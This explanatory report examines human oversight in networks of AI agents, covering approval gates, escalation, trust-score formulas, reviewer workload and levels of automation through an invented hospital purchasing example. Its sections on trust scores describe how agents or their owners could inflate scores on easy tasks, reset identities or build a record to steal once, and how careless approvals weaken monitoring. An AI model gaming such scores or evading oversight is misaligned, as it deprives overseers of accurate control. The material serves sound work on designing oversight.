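# Human oversight in networks of AI agents: roles, escalation and the right to override

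## What is a governed network of AI agents, and where are the people in it?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. Most current agents combine a large language model (a program that produces text in response to text) with software that turns the model's output into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how such an agent works as a loop: it plans how to make progress on a task, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A person who asks a chatbot which surgical gloves to buy reads the answer before anything happens, but a person who asks an agent to restock them may not learn what it ordered until the invoice arrives.

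An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it works. In a delegation chain, a person gives a task to one agent, which passes parts of it to other agents, and these may pass on parts in turn. An agent that divides a task and assigns the parts is called an orchestrator. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress that a delegator hands over authority and responsibility as well as work. This makes long chains awkward, because the person at the top has in some sense authorised a payment by an agent three steps away, possibly without knowing that the agent exists.

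An invented example is the purchasing network of a hospital group, which is the principal. The group's planning agent tracks stock and works out what the hospitals need, then delegates the purchases to a buying agent. The buying agent negotiates price and delivery with a supplier's agent and works with a payment agent that pays the bill. Together the agents take 1,000 actions an hour, of which 5 are harmful, such as a payment to the wrong account or an order for ten times the quantity needed. Two human reviewers monitor the network. The figures are not from a real network and were chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

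IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes three ways to arrange agents. In a sequential set-up, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. In a supervisor set-up, one agent calls on specialists. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand over to each other when needed. The hospital network mixes the first two patterns, as real systems often do.

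### What makes a network governed

A network of AI agents is governed when the agents have identities, permissions and records, and when software enforces rules on them while they act. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research, list much the same elements among ten principles for managing agents, under names such as traceable identity, least privilege and auditability. They add interruptibility and human oversight.

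In the hospital network, identity lets the payment agent distinguish the buying agent's instructions from forged ones, and lets an investigator trace both agents back to the hospital group. Permissions limit what each agent can reach. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to shrink along the chain, so that an agent delegating part of its task can pass on only the access that part needs. A buying agent with a monthly budget would thus give the payment agent authority to settle one invoice, and an attacker who captured the payment agent would gain little. The record of who instructed whom, and what followed, allows people to reconstruct mistakes.

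Enforcement is the element that designers can most easily seem to provide when they haven't. An instruction telling the buying agent to ask before spending more than 10,000 euros doesn't enforce that limit, because the agent may fail to follow it. A payment system can enforce it by rejecting any larger transfer that a person hasn't approved. IMDA makes this distinction in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent. It says organisations should enforce human approval through system-level controls where they can, since an agent may bypass or "forget" instructions in its prompt.

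How far such rules extend depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules, such as a marketplace's. Open environments have no central authority, and an agent may deal with others that nobody vouches for. The hospital group has singular governance over its planning, buying and payment agents. It does not control the supplier's agent, which acts for a business that wants a higher price, so it must rely on a contract or a platform's terms when dealing with that agent. The hospital's staff can halt their own payment agent at any moment, but once the money has reached the supplier, they need the supplier's cooperation or a court to get it back.

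### Reputation, trust and trust scores

Many designs for larger networks would let an agent's past conduct determine how freely it may act. Writers on the subject tend to use "reputation" and "trust" interchangeably, which causes practical problems.

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish an agent's reputation, which is the shared record of its past conduct, from trust, which is one party's judgment about the agent for a particular task. If the supplier's agent has completed 2,000 orders for bandages without a complaint, every hospital that consults the record sees the same history. Yet one hospital may accept the agent for a first order of pacemakers while another refuses, without either being wrong. The paper defines trust both as the delegator's degree of belief that an agent will do the task as intended and as the private threshold that the delegator sets. These definitions are compatible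 if the threshold means the amount of belief a given task requires.

Trust in this sense does not require a numerical score. In experiments where checking used up resources, *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how much less agents checked a teammate's work than copies of the same model with no memory of that teammate. Agents stopped checking once the teammate had a reliable record. A single failure made them check more again, and trust returned to its earlier level only gradually.

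A trust score, by contrast, is a number computed from an agent's record and used to set what the agent may do and how closely others check it. The formulas vary between designs, but in each one software compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result. In *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026), a proposal built on a blockchain (a ledger that many parties keep jointly), an agent whose score drops below a revocation threshold can lose its access or forfeit credits it deposited in advance. People choose the thresholds, but a program applies the penalty automatically, and nobody has to review the agent first.

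A single score is convenient, but it cannot show that an agent is reliable with bandages and untested with pacemakers. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and they discuss a portfolio of credentials for specific skills as a remedy. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of designs, recommends that evaluators report separate results on several dimensions for a whole network, because a single score would hide which part is weak. One of those dimensions is whether delegated permissions still match what the principal intended.

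### Where people come in

An overseer is a person whose task is to watch, approve, correct or stop agents. How often an agent needs one depends on its autonomy level, which is how far it may go on a given kind of task before a person must act. IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement. In the most cautious, a person approves every action. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, and in the third, only at critical steps or failures. In the fourth, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later. The level depends as much on the kind of task as on the agent. Dayos, a software company whose experience IMDA reports, lets an agent resolve password resets without an engineer, requires an engineer's sign-off on repairs to failed connections between systems, and bars the agent from security changes.

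An approval gate is a point where an agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. The hospital could set one at 10,000 euros, so that the payment agent cannot settle a larger invoice without a reviewer's approval. That reviewer is in the loop, approving actions before they happen. A reviewer on the loop watches the agents act and steps in when needed. Not everyone uses these terms the same way. At a London conference covered in Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue*, Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey used "in the loop" for a person who can redirect the agent while it works, and "in command" for one who must sign off on every binding action.

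Escalation means passing a decision from an agent to a person or to a higher reviewer. When the supplier's agent offers a substitute for a drug that has run out, the buying agent might escalate the offer to a pharmacist instead of accepting it. In an override, a person blocks, changes, stops or reverses what agents decide. Cancelling the order and shutting down the buying agent are both overrides. Escalation depends on the agent, or software around it, detecting that a decision calls for a person, but an override has to work even when both fail to detect this.

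### What exists and what people have only proposed

Coding agents are the clearest deployed case. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools closely, observed in March that coding agents widely support subagents, which are helpers that handle parts of a main agent's task. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that each subagent in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has its own instructions, tools and permissions and returns its results to the main agent. Codex, OpenAI's rival product, can run several subagents in parallel and combine their results. By default, a main agent in Codex can create subagents, but those subagents cannot create more, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. The chain therefore runs from a person to an agent to a subagent, one step shorter than the hospital's chain.

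These products have approval gates as well. An approval request from a Codex subagent can reach the user even while they are looking at something else, with a label showing which agent sent it. If no one is available to answer, the action fails and the error goes back to the agent above. LangChain's *Approval modes* describes a coding agent that by default asks before it edits files, runs commands or delegates work to a subagent, so adding an agent to the chain requires a person's consent.

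However, software is already starting to replace the person who approves an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which Claude Code asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. Users approve 97% of these prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In auto mode, a second AI model reviews each action. Control returns to the user if that model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, which amounts to an escalation rule in a mass-market product.

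Networks of agents seem less common outside programming. Reid and colleagues consulted companies including insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces, and found that by mid-2026 few of them were deliberately building systems of connected agents. Customer-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits, and often only one was active at a time. The sample was small and the field moves quickly, so this is weak evidence about the whole economy, but it suggests that the hospital network is ahead of common practice.

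*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small commercial trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money in its first month. A later version, with better models and oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Adding a supervising agent evidently did not guarantee good results with different customers.

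Open markets of agents are still mostly designs. Tomašev and colleagues propose one in which delegators advertise tasks, agents from many owners bid for them, and each agent carries a verifiable reputation from one job to the next. No comparable market has yet produced evidence of how well human oversight would work in it. Evidence about people supervising agents comes largely from single products and simulations, so any conclusion about networks has to be extrapolated from these. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe practice around multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research.

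### Faster than people can read

In all of these systems, human reviewers have difficulty keeping pace with the agents. Reid and colleagues list this among the basic risk factors, because agents act faster and in greater numbers than reviewers can meaningfully scrutinise. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

If the hospital's two reviewers split 1,000 actions an hour equally, each has 7.2 seconds per action, with no breaks. Suppose a proper check, which includes opening the order and comparing it with the stock records, takes two minutes. The two reviewers can then check 60 actions an hour between them. If they pick these at random, they will come across about one harmful action every three hours, while the network produces fifteen in that time. Checking every action would take 34 reviewers. The hospital could instead keep its two reviewers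 and put an approval gate before every action, but the network would then slow to 60 actions an hour and lose most of the speed that presumably justified building it.

Reviewers on the loop avoid the queue, but they may be too late to stop a payment, which may clear before anyone has opened the record. Some harmful actions also look harmless even to a person who has time to read them. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure, which causes later steps to order far too much or too little. If the hospital's planning agent made that error, the buying agent would still place the order correctly, and the payment agent would pay the right supplier the right price. A reviewer who checked only the payment would find a valid invoice that matched a valid order.

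## How do trust scores decide how closely an agent is watched?

The hospital's two reviewers can check only 60 of the 1,000 actions that the agents take in an hour. Choosing at random would give an agent with thousands of clean orders the same scrutiny as one that joined the network this morning. Several designs therefore use trust scores to automatically direct more checks to agents with short or poor records.

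### From a result to a permission

After each task, software records how it turned out, updates the agent's score and compares the score with thresholds that somebody has chosen. It then widens or narrows what the agent may do before a person must act. In the hospital, a buying agent might need approval for every order until its score passes 0.9. After that, only one order in twenty might be checked.

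*Skillsets on the Chain* updates an agent's score with an exponential moving average, a running average in which older results gradually lose weight:

T_new = ρT_old + (1 − ρ)s

T_old is the score before the latest result, s is the latest result on a scale from 0 to 1, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the past counts. In that proposal, s measures whether a skill the agent submitted performs as advertised. The hospital could apply the same rule to orders, with s = 1 for a success and s = 0 for a failure.

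If ρ is 0.95 and a new buying agent starts at 0.5, each success closes 5% of the gap between its score and 1. After n successes in a row the gap is 0.5 × 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 0.1 when n is 32. So 32 small orders for bandages raise the score above 0.9, and the software stops requiring approval for every order. If the next order fails, the score drops to about 0.86. The formula doesn't include the size of the loss, so a box of the wrong gloves and a large payment to a thief each lower the score by 0.045. Seven more small successes bring it back above 0.9.

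An agent can stay above the threshold without a clean record. In the long run its score averages its success rate, so an agent that fails every twentieth order will have a score that moves between about 0.92 and 0.97. The hospital network as a whole, with 5 harmful actions in 1,000, would average 0.995, but whether that is acceptable depends on what the five actions were.

Changing ρ does not solve this, because ρ controls both how fast an agent gains trust and how fast it loses it, and a cautious hospital would want slow gains and quick losses. With ρ at 0.8, a failure lowers the score of an agent just above the threshold by about 0.18, but a newcomer needs only 8 successes to reach the threshold. With ρ at 0.99, a newcomer needs 161 successes, but a failure lowers the score by less than 0.01.

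Weighting results by what was at stake comes closer. If an order for 100 euros counts as one result, an order for 2,000 euros can count as twenty, which means applying the rule twenty times.

| What happens | Score if every order counts once | Score if orders count by value |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 32 orders of 100 euros succeed | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One order of 2,000 euros fails | 0.86 | 0.32 |
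| 7 more orders of 100 euros succeed | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| A further 31 such orders succeed | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The weights also magnify success. Two good orders of 2,000 euros would raise a newcomer's score from 0.5 to 0.94, so a designer might count failures in full and cap the credit for any one success. The weights penalize a failure only after the money has gone. An owner who built up an agent's record in order to steal once won't care about its next score, so the hospital also needs a limit on order size that applies at any score.

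### What a higher score buys

Tomašev and colleagues call the general idea graduated authority. Agents with little trust work under mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, a reputation above the threshold can earn an agent standing permissions. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, even an agent with that reputation would get access for only one task at a time, in some cases only after a person approves. Under this proposal, 32 good orders for bandages would not be enough to let the buying agent order pacemakers on its own.

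*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026), a position paper on running companies with agents, proposes a finer-grained version that gives each of an agent's skills one of four trust levels. At "shadow", the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At "assist", a person must approve each draft first. At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts and a person spot-checks a fraction of the results. At "full", the agent acts freely, subject to later audit. During the same call, a sales agent could hold "full" for judging whether a customer is worth pursuing and "shadow" for negotiating the contract. Legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a set amount always require approval, regardless of the agent's trust levels for other skills.

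Ordinary software with fixed rules may lower a skill's level after a severe drop in performance, but only a person may raise it. The language models cannot write to the field that holds the level. This makes trust slow to gain and quick to lose, which the moving average cannot do. The drawback is that someone has to decide on every promotion, and Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how ordinary results should bear on that decision. They also propose time to full autonomy as the main measure of a pilot project, read alongside the rates of regression and rollback. A manager judged on that measure has a reason to promote skills early.

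In telecommunications, Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, propose a score for the tools that agents call, such as a program that recommends antenna settings. Their work comes from the equipment maker Ericsson. A tool starts at 100 and loses points for five kinds of evidence: recommendations that drift from an approved baseline, access to equipment outside its declared scope, worse network performance after its changes, inconsistent answers, and other anomalies. Each penalty p runs from 0 to 100 and has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1:

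score = 100 − (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₅p₅), with a floor of 0

In one example, a faulty update causes a drift penalty of 60, which at a weight of 0.3 subtracts 18 points from a score of 100. A drop in network performance and an anomaly take off another 10 and 3 points, leaving 69. This is below the default threshold of 70 for closer monitoring, so the tool moves from "Trusted" to "Monitored". Below 50 it can become "Restricted", which means it may read data but not change anything, and below 20 it can become "Revoked". A tool returns from "Monitored" to "Trusted" automatically after 14 clean days if its score is at least 80. To leave "Restricted" or "Revoked", it normally needs the network operator's approval.

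A trusted tool can fall only one step at a time. If a single disaster takes its score from 80 to below 20, it moves only to "Monitored", where by default it keeps its operating rights for 24 hours before it can be restricted. Sharma and colleagues want to keep a brief disturbance, such as a spike during maintenance, from disabling a useful tool. That is sensible for antenna settings, which an engineer can reset. But letting the hospital's payment agent continue making payments for a day after a disaster would defeat the purpose of the score, so any design of this kind also needs a separate way to cut off an agent whose score collapses.

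Staked tokens add a financial penalty. *Governing the Agent-to-Agent Economy of Trust via Progressive Decentralization* (Chaffer, 2025) sketches a scheme in which each agent has tokens permanently tied to it and locks some up as collateral before a task. Filtering spam would need a small stake and surgical robotics a large one. An agent that misbehaved would automatically lose part of its stake, and repeated offences would lead to temporary exclusion. A panel of people could review disputed large penalties, and people could reverse a penalty caused by a false alarm.

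Collateral deters theft only as well as theft is detected. If one theft in ten is detected, and the thief keeps the takings either way, the collateral has to exceed ten times the takings before theft loses money on average. Collateral therefore cannot replace reviewers, because someone still has to detect the theft.

### What anyone has tested

Graduated authority, the four levels and the staked tokens are supported only by argument, not by experiments. The other two designs have some experimental evidence, but it concerns related questions.

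*Skillsets on the Chain* describes a prototype in which an AI model checks whether submitted skills match their descriptions. In one test, it passed all 40 honest AI models and caught all 10 that the team had falsified. In another, on 171 skills in the form of scripts and instructions from a public collection, its verdicts on individual features agreed with human labels 84% of the time. It performed worst on descriptions of how a skill behaves. These tests covered the quality of s, the number that goes into the formula, but not the formula itself or its thresholds.

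Sharma and colleagues simulated a network of three vendors, 15 agents and 30 tools 1,000 times. On average, a degraded tool affected 7.7 services before containment when nobody managed trust, 3.8 when each vendor kept its scores to itself, and 3.0 when vendors immediately warned each other. Because the simulation took the faults and message delays as given, it shows how much a fast warning helps but gives little evidence about whether a low score identifies a bad tool. The team also built a working prototype and confirmed that tools move between the states as the rules require.

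Their design did less well at identifying which other tools are affected when one loses trust. It deducts points from the tools that depend on that one, half as many at each further step. In 200 extra runs, this caught 92% of the affected tools, but 32% of the tools it flagged were not affected. The team accepts false alarms as the safer kind of error. In a network where a low score sends work to human reviewers, though, these false alarms would use up the attention the score was meant to save.

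### Scores that agents have not earned

The weakness that writers mention most often is that an agent can build a good record on easy tasks, as happened with the 32 orders for bandages, though no deception was involved there. Giving more weight to high-stakes tasks helps, as do credentials for specific skills. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest scoring how an agent works as well as what it delivers, such as whether its reasoning is clear and whether it followed safety procedures. This gives a reviewer more evidence, but they concede that a model's written reasoning does not always match what happens inside it.

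Scoring each skill separately also avoids using one number for many abilities, but each check then counts toward only one skill. If each skill needs 32 supervised successes, an agent with ten skills needs 320. At two minutes a check, a reviewer would spend 64 minutes on one skill and more than ten and a half hours on all ten. A hospital with three agents has time for this, but one that constantly meets new suppliers' agents probably doesn't, and will be tempted to use a good score in one skill in place of a score in another.

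A higher starting score helps honest newcomers, but it also rewards owners who give a badly scored agent a new identity. If the buying agent's score has fallen to 0.3, its owner can raise it to 0.5 by registering the agent again under a new name. A starting score of 0 removes that incentive, but honest newcomers then need 45 successes to pass 0.9. Sharma and colleagues separate the starting score from trusted status. A new tool begins with all 100 points but spends at least seven days in a "Learning" state, under closer monitoring, before it can count as trusted. Each repeated revocation doubles the waiting period, up to eight times its original length. This assumes that the tool comes back under its old identity, and the waiting period provides little evidence about a tool that did little work during it.

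Chaffer would tie an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its hardware, software and behaviour, which makes it harder to start over under a new identity. But software also changes for innocent reasons. If a supplier replaces the model inside its agent, a strict fingerprint would erase the agent's record, while a loose one would let the new model inherit trust that the old one earned. Larsen and Moghaddam point to evidence that a new model version can behave worse than the last. It seems reasonable to lower an agent's trust level after such a change until it has shown that it still works, although each change would then require more checking.

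Other parties can also damage a score unfairly. Five false reports of failure in a row would lower the buying agent's score from 0.90 to 0.70. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, panels of human experts or AI agents would settle disputes, and audits would separate an agent's own failures from harm caused by a malicious instruction. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that vendors in their telecom design have an incentive to exaggerate faults in a competitor's tools and play down faults in their own. Logs may reveal this afterwards, but the design cannot detect it as it happens.

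### Trust between agents without a score

Agents also adjust how closely they watch each other when nobody has given them a formula. *Trust Between AI Agents* shows an example in an escape game with four agents. Each agent knows the answer to one puzzle, and the group escapes only if one of them volunteers the correct combined password. An agent can pay a coin to check another's puzzle. A wrong password kills the agent that volunteers it, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Three of the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that makes it reliable or unreliable.

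Four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85% when their partner was always right. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3. One of the two smaller models cut back slightly, and the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly cut back at all. After the partner made a mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed their extra checks at that partner, while the two larger Claude models also increased their checks on agents that had made no errors.

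Two failures in consecutive games left more lasting suspicion than two failures several games apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable partner when the failures came together, compared with 24% when they were apart. A moving average that gives recent failures more weight would rank the two cases the other way round, because the second failure was more recent when the failures were spread out. An agent's own choice of whom to check can therefore differ from what the official score suggests. Even if a hospital sets its thresholds carefully, its planning agent may have stopped checking the buying agent's work without anyone noticing.

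More checking did not produce better results in the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and did worst, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. That result depends a good deal on the game's rules, which punish delay with death, whereas a late order for bandages does a hospital very little harm. The experiment also used simple arithmetic puzzles, a scripted partner and only five to ten runs for most conditions, so the percentages are unlikely to carry over to purchasing. The differences between models are more informative, because they suggest that replacing one model with another can change how much checking happens in a network without anyone deciding to change it.

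### How careless approval raises a score

All of these rules depend on someone or something recording failures as failures. A careless human reviewer who misses failures makes the agent look better than it is. The higher score then reduces review, which leaves fewer chances to discover the mistake.

Suppose a buying agent gets one order in five harmfully wrong, and a reviewer sees every order. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance that they block a harmful order. If a block counts as a failure and an approval as a success, the agent's average score will be 1 − 0.2r. With a careful reviewer (r = 0.9), the score settles around 0.82, below the threshold of 0.9, so the agent stays under full review. If the reviewer is careless (r = 0.25), the score settles around 0.95 and the software cuts review to one order in twenty.

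What happens next depends on how the software treats orders that nobody looked at. If they count as successes, the average score rises above 0.99. Replacing the careless reviewer with the careful one no longer helps, because the careful one sees too few orders to bring the score down. Even if every single order were harmful, checks on one in twenty by a reviewer with an r of 0.9 would leave the average at about 0.955, still above the threshold. (This assumes that no harm comes to light in another way, such as a supplier's complaint.)

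In at least one proposal, by Tomašev and colleagues, the market would treat a task as successful unless the delegator puts up money to challenge it within a set period. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that people who receive too many requests may start approving them by habit. The paper does not connect these two points, but together they produce the loop.

A trust score based on approvals might mean very little. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests. If each approval counted as a success, its score would be about 0.97 whether or not the users had read the requests.

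Part of the remedy is to leave the score unchanged when nobody has checked an order. The bad agent's score would then settle at 1 − 0.2r again, and a careful reviewer could slowly bring it back below the threshold. Tomašev and colleagues would also lower a score retroactively when an error surfaces, even after the period for challenges has closed. This helps with mistakes that eventually become obvious, such as a missing delivery, but much less with an overpriced contract that nobody compares with another.

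The telecom design has an advantage because most of its penalties come from network data, and measured outcomes are better evidence than approvals. But its penalty for reaching equipment outside a tool's scope disappears as soon as the operator acknowledges the violation, so an operator can restore the lost points by clicking through alerts without investigating anything. Requiring a person to approve each promotion, as Larsen and Moghaddam do, does not break the loop either if that person relies on a long list of approvals from the "assist" stage. They would need to know how carefully reviewers had checked those drafts.

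### Who sets the weights and thresholds

Weights and thresholds determine how much harm an organisation will tolerate before a person reviews an agent's work, and the designs differ on who sets them. Larsen and Moghaddam give this choice to designated people in the company. Tomašev and colleagues let each delegator set a private threshold, but some kinds of task, such as financial transactions and the handling of health data, would always require verification. They argue that without this minimum requirement, agents competing on price and speed would have an incentive to skip expensive checks.

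Sharma and colleagues leave the settings to network operators and suggest stricter ones for safety-critical services. A score of 65 would restrict a tool under their strict example but would not even trigger closer monitoring under their lenient one. The score alone therefore means little to an outsider, and they say other companies should act on the tool's state, such as "Restricted", instead. But the vendor that owns the tool computes that state using its own thresholds. A hospital that relied on a supplier's rating of the supplier's own agent would likewise depend on the supplier's thresholds.

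Chaffer would put the size of forfeits to a vote in which an agent's voting power grows with the square root of its stake. This limits the influence of large holders but rewards agents that split their stake among false identities. An agent with 100 tokens would have 10 votes, but could get 100 by giving one token to each of 100 false identities. The proposal includes caps and auditors to catch this. Letting agents vote on penalties that apply to them is also hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping people in control.

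Within a single organisation, the number of staff may influence the threshold most. The hospital's two reviewers will fall behind unless about 940 of every 1,000 actions go through unchecked. A manager can always find a threshold that achieves this, but finding out whether it is safe would require a separate check of the orders that went through, and the same two reviewers would have to make time for it.

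## What jobs do people do in such a network, and how many agents can one person oversee?

In the hospital, the two people who approve orders would also audit those that went through unreviewed. Auditing is a different job from approving, because an auditor sees a payment the week after it is made, too late to prevent it. Somebody also has to write the purchasing rules, handle disputes with suppliers and unload the boxes.

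### Who sees and decides what

In the hospital network, the jobs might divide like this:

| Job | What the person sees | What they decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and rules | Spending, past failures, proposed limits | What agents may do, and when a person must act | What each kind of mistake would cost |
| Approving single actions | One order and the evidence for it | Yes, no or a change | Whether the ward really needs the goods |
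| Monitoring | The status of every agent, and alerts | Whether to step in, and where | What normal work looks like, and how to stop each agent |
| Auditing afterwards | Records of finished work | Whether the work was sound | What a hidden error would look like |
| Settling disputes | Both sides' accounts and the logs | Who bears a loss, and whether a decision stands | What each agent had authority to do |
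| Doing tasks that agents assign | An instruction, and the goods themselves | How to do the task, and whether to query it | What the task is for, and whom to call |

A person who sets rules makes decisions about future orders. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing those decisions into a specification, which lists the agents, their tools and data, and the points where work must pause for a person. It also limits what the agents may do and how the network may change while it runs, and separate software enforces these limits. The hospital's purchasing director could use such a specification to stop the planning agent from adding a second buying agent. Their prototype demonstrates some of the enforcement, but even good enforcement doesn't help if the director chose the wrong limits.

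An approver can be present and still have no effect. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), oversight of a running agent requires a boundary on the agent's authority, a checkpoint that reflects the risk, an independent basis for judgment, and the power to stop the action. For example, a hospital reviewer who reads only the buying agent's summary of an order has no independent basis for judging the order.

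Monitoring agents means waiting for something to need attention, and people often miss it when it does. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at their own organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once. Ten of them arranged their screens so they could see every agent at a glance, and some watched for a spinning icon to stop. Even so, the events they missed most consistently were errors and questions from agents, which needed an immediate response. Some found that an agent had been waiting for them to answer.

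Auditors have more time, but they need to know which evidence would reveal a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents' work on code. When they missed a hidden defect, they had usually run tests and inspected outputs that could not have exposed it. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes similar shortcuts among experienced developers, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. A hospital auditor who accepts every invoice that matches its order is likewise assuming that a matching invoice is correct.

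Settling a dispute requires records of what happened and of what each agent was authorized to do. Suppose the supplier claims that the buying agent agreed to a higher price. The message log may show that it did, but whoever settles the dispute also needs to know whether the agent had permission. The reviewer who approved the order is a poor choice to settle the dispute, because they would be judging their own decision.

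Agents can also give work to people. The hospital's planning agent cannot unload a lorry, so it might tell a storeroom clerk to do it. If the buying agent has ordered ten times too many gloves, the clerk may be the first person to see the mistake. But clerks don't always feel free to question an instruction. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation for a gap in status or experience that discourages people from speaking up. They apply it to agents that fail to challenge a request, but it also fits the clerk. Clerks need to know that they are allowed to refuse a delivery.

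### People outside the network and people with scores

A patient whose usual drug has run out may receive a substitute because the buying agent accepted one. The patient sees a different pill but has no part in the decision and may never learn that an agent made it, so a legal right to object would be of little use. *When Agents Act Unwatched* separates oversight, which determines when an agent may proceed or must stop, from governance, which covers who authorised an action, who may question it and what repair is still possible. The patient depends on governance, because an approval step in the purchasing office protects them only if the reviewer thinks of them.

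The network may also score the people who work in it. Tomašev and colleagues point to ride-hailing and logistics, where software already allocates tasks to workers, sets performance measures and enforces rules of behaviour. They cite a growing literature that links such systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks. Their framework covers human workers as well as AI agents, so a delivery driver could in principle carry a reputation from one job to the next.

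The weaknesses of trust scores would then affect people's livelihoods. Suppose one driver serves city hospitals and makes 98% of deliveries on time, while another serves mountain clinics and makes 88% on time. The second driver would fall below a score threshold of 0.9, despite possibly being the better driver, and could lose shifts, whereas an agent below the threshold loses permissions. Drivers therefore need to see which deliveries counted toward their score, and they need a person with the authority to correct it.

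### Levels of automation

Engineers were ranking ways to divide work between people and machines long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978 for the remote control of undersea equipment, according to the short history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, condensed the ten levels into six:

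| Original level | What the computer does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | A clerk orders gloves by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Software lists every supplier |
| 3 | Offers a selection | Software shortlists three suppliers |
| 4–5 | Suggests one action and takes it if the person approves | An order waits for a reviewer's yes |
| 6 | Suggests one action and takes it unless the person vetoes it in time | An order goes out after ten minutes unless a reviewer stops it |
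| 7–10 | Decides and acts without the person | A reviewer may read about the order later |

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the person does nothing. If the reviewer isn't paying attention, the purchase of the gloves has to wait at level 5 but goes through at level 6.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens extended the scale in 2000 by applying it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) traces how later work on software development adopted this approach. Rating each function separately is useful for the hospital because a single level for the whole network would hide a gap. A reviewer may approve every order, which looks like level 5, while the planning agent gathers and analyses stock figures on its own. No person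 would then oversee the stage where an invented stock figure would enter.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver deals only with obstacles and consequential actions. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene. The ARC framework, which sorts companies' own agents by risk, has adopted these levels.

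In this scheme the user may itself be an AI agent. The payment agent's user is the buying agent, so the payment agent could operate at the approver level without any person approving its payments. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. A hospital given such a certificate by a supplier would still have to ask who the approver was. The level alone also indicates little about harm. As Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that needs one simple approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as one that needs none.

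A person's role can also change several times during a task. Sheridan's older account of supervising machines had five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers supervising coding agents and asked them to draw diagrams of how they worked. Their framework has seven stages, including waiting, reviewing, fixing the work by hand and turning repeated guidance into reusable instructions. A developer may act as monitor, auditor and rule-setter within the same hour. A hospital would probably divide these jobs among several people, so the auditor's findings would have to reach the director who writes the rules.

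### How oversight changes with experience

The largest body of data on what overseers do comes from a single company, Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's API, which other businesses use to build on its models. Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning the agent acted without asking. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

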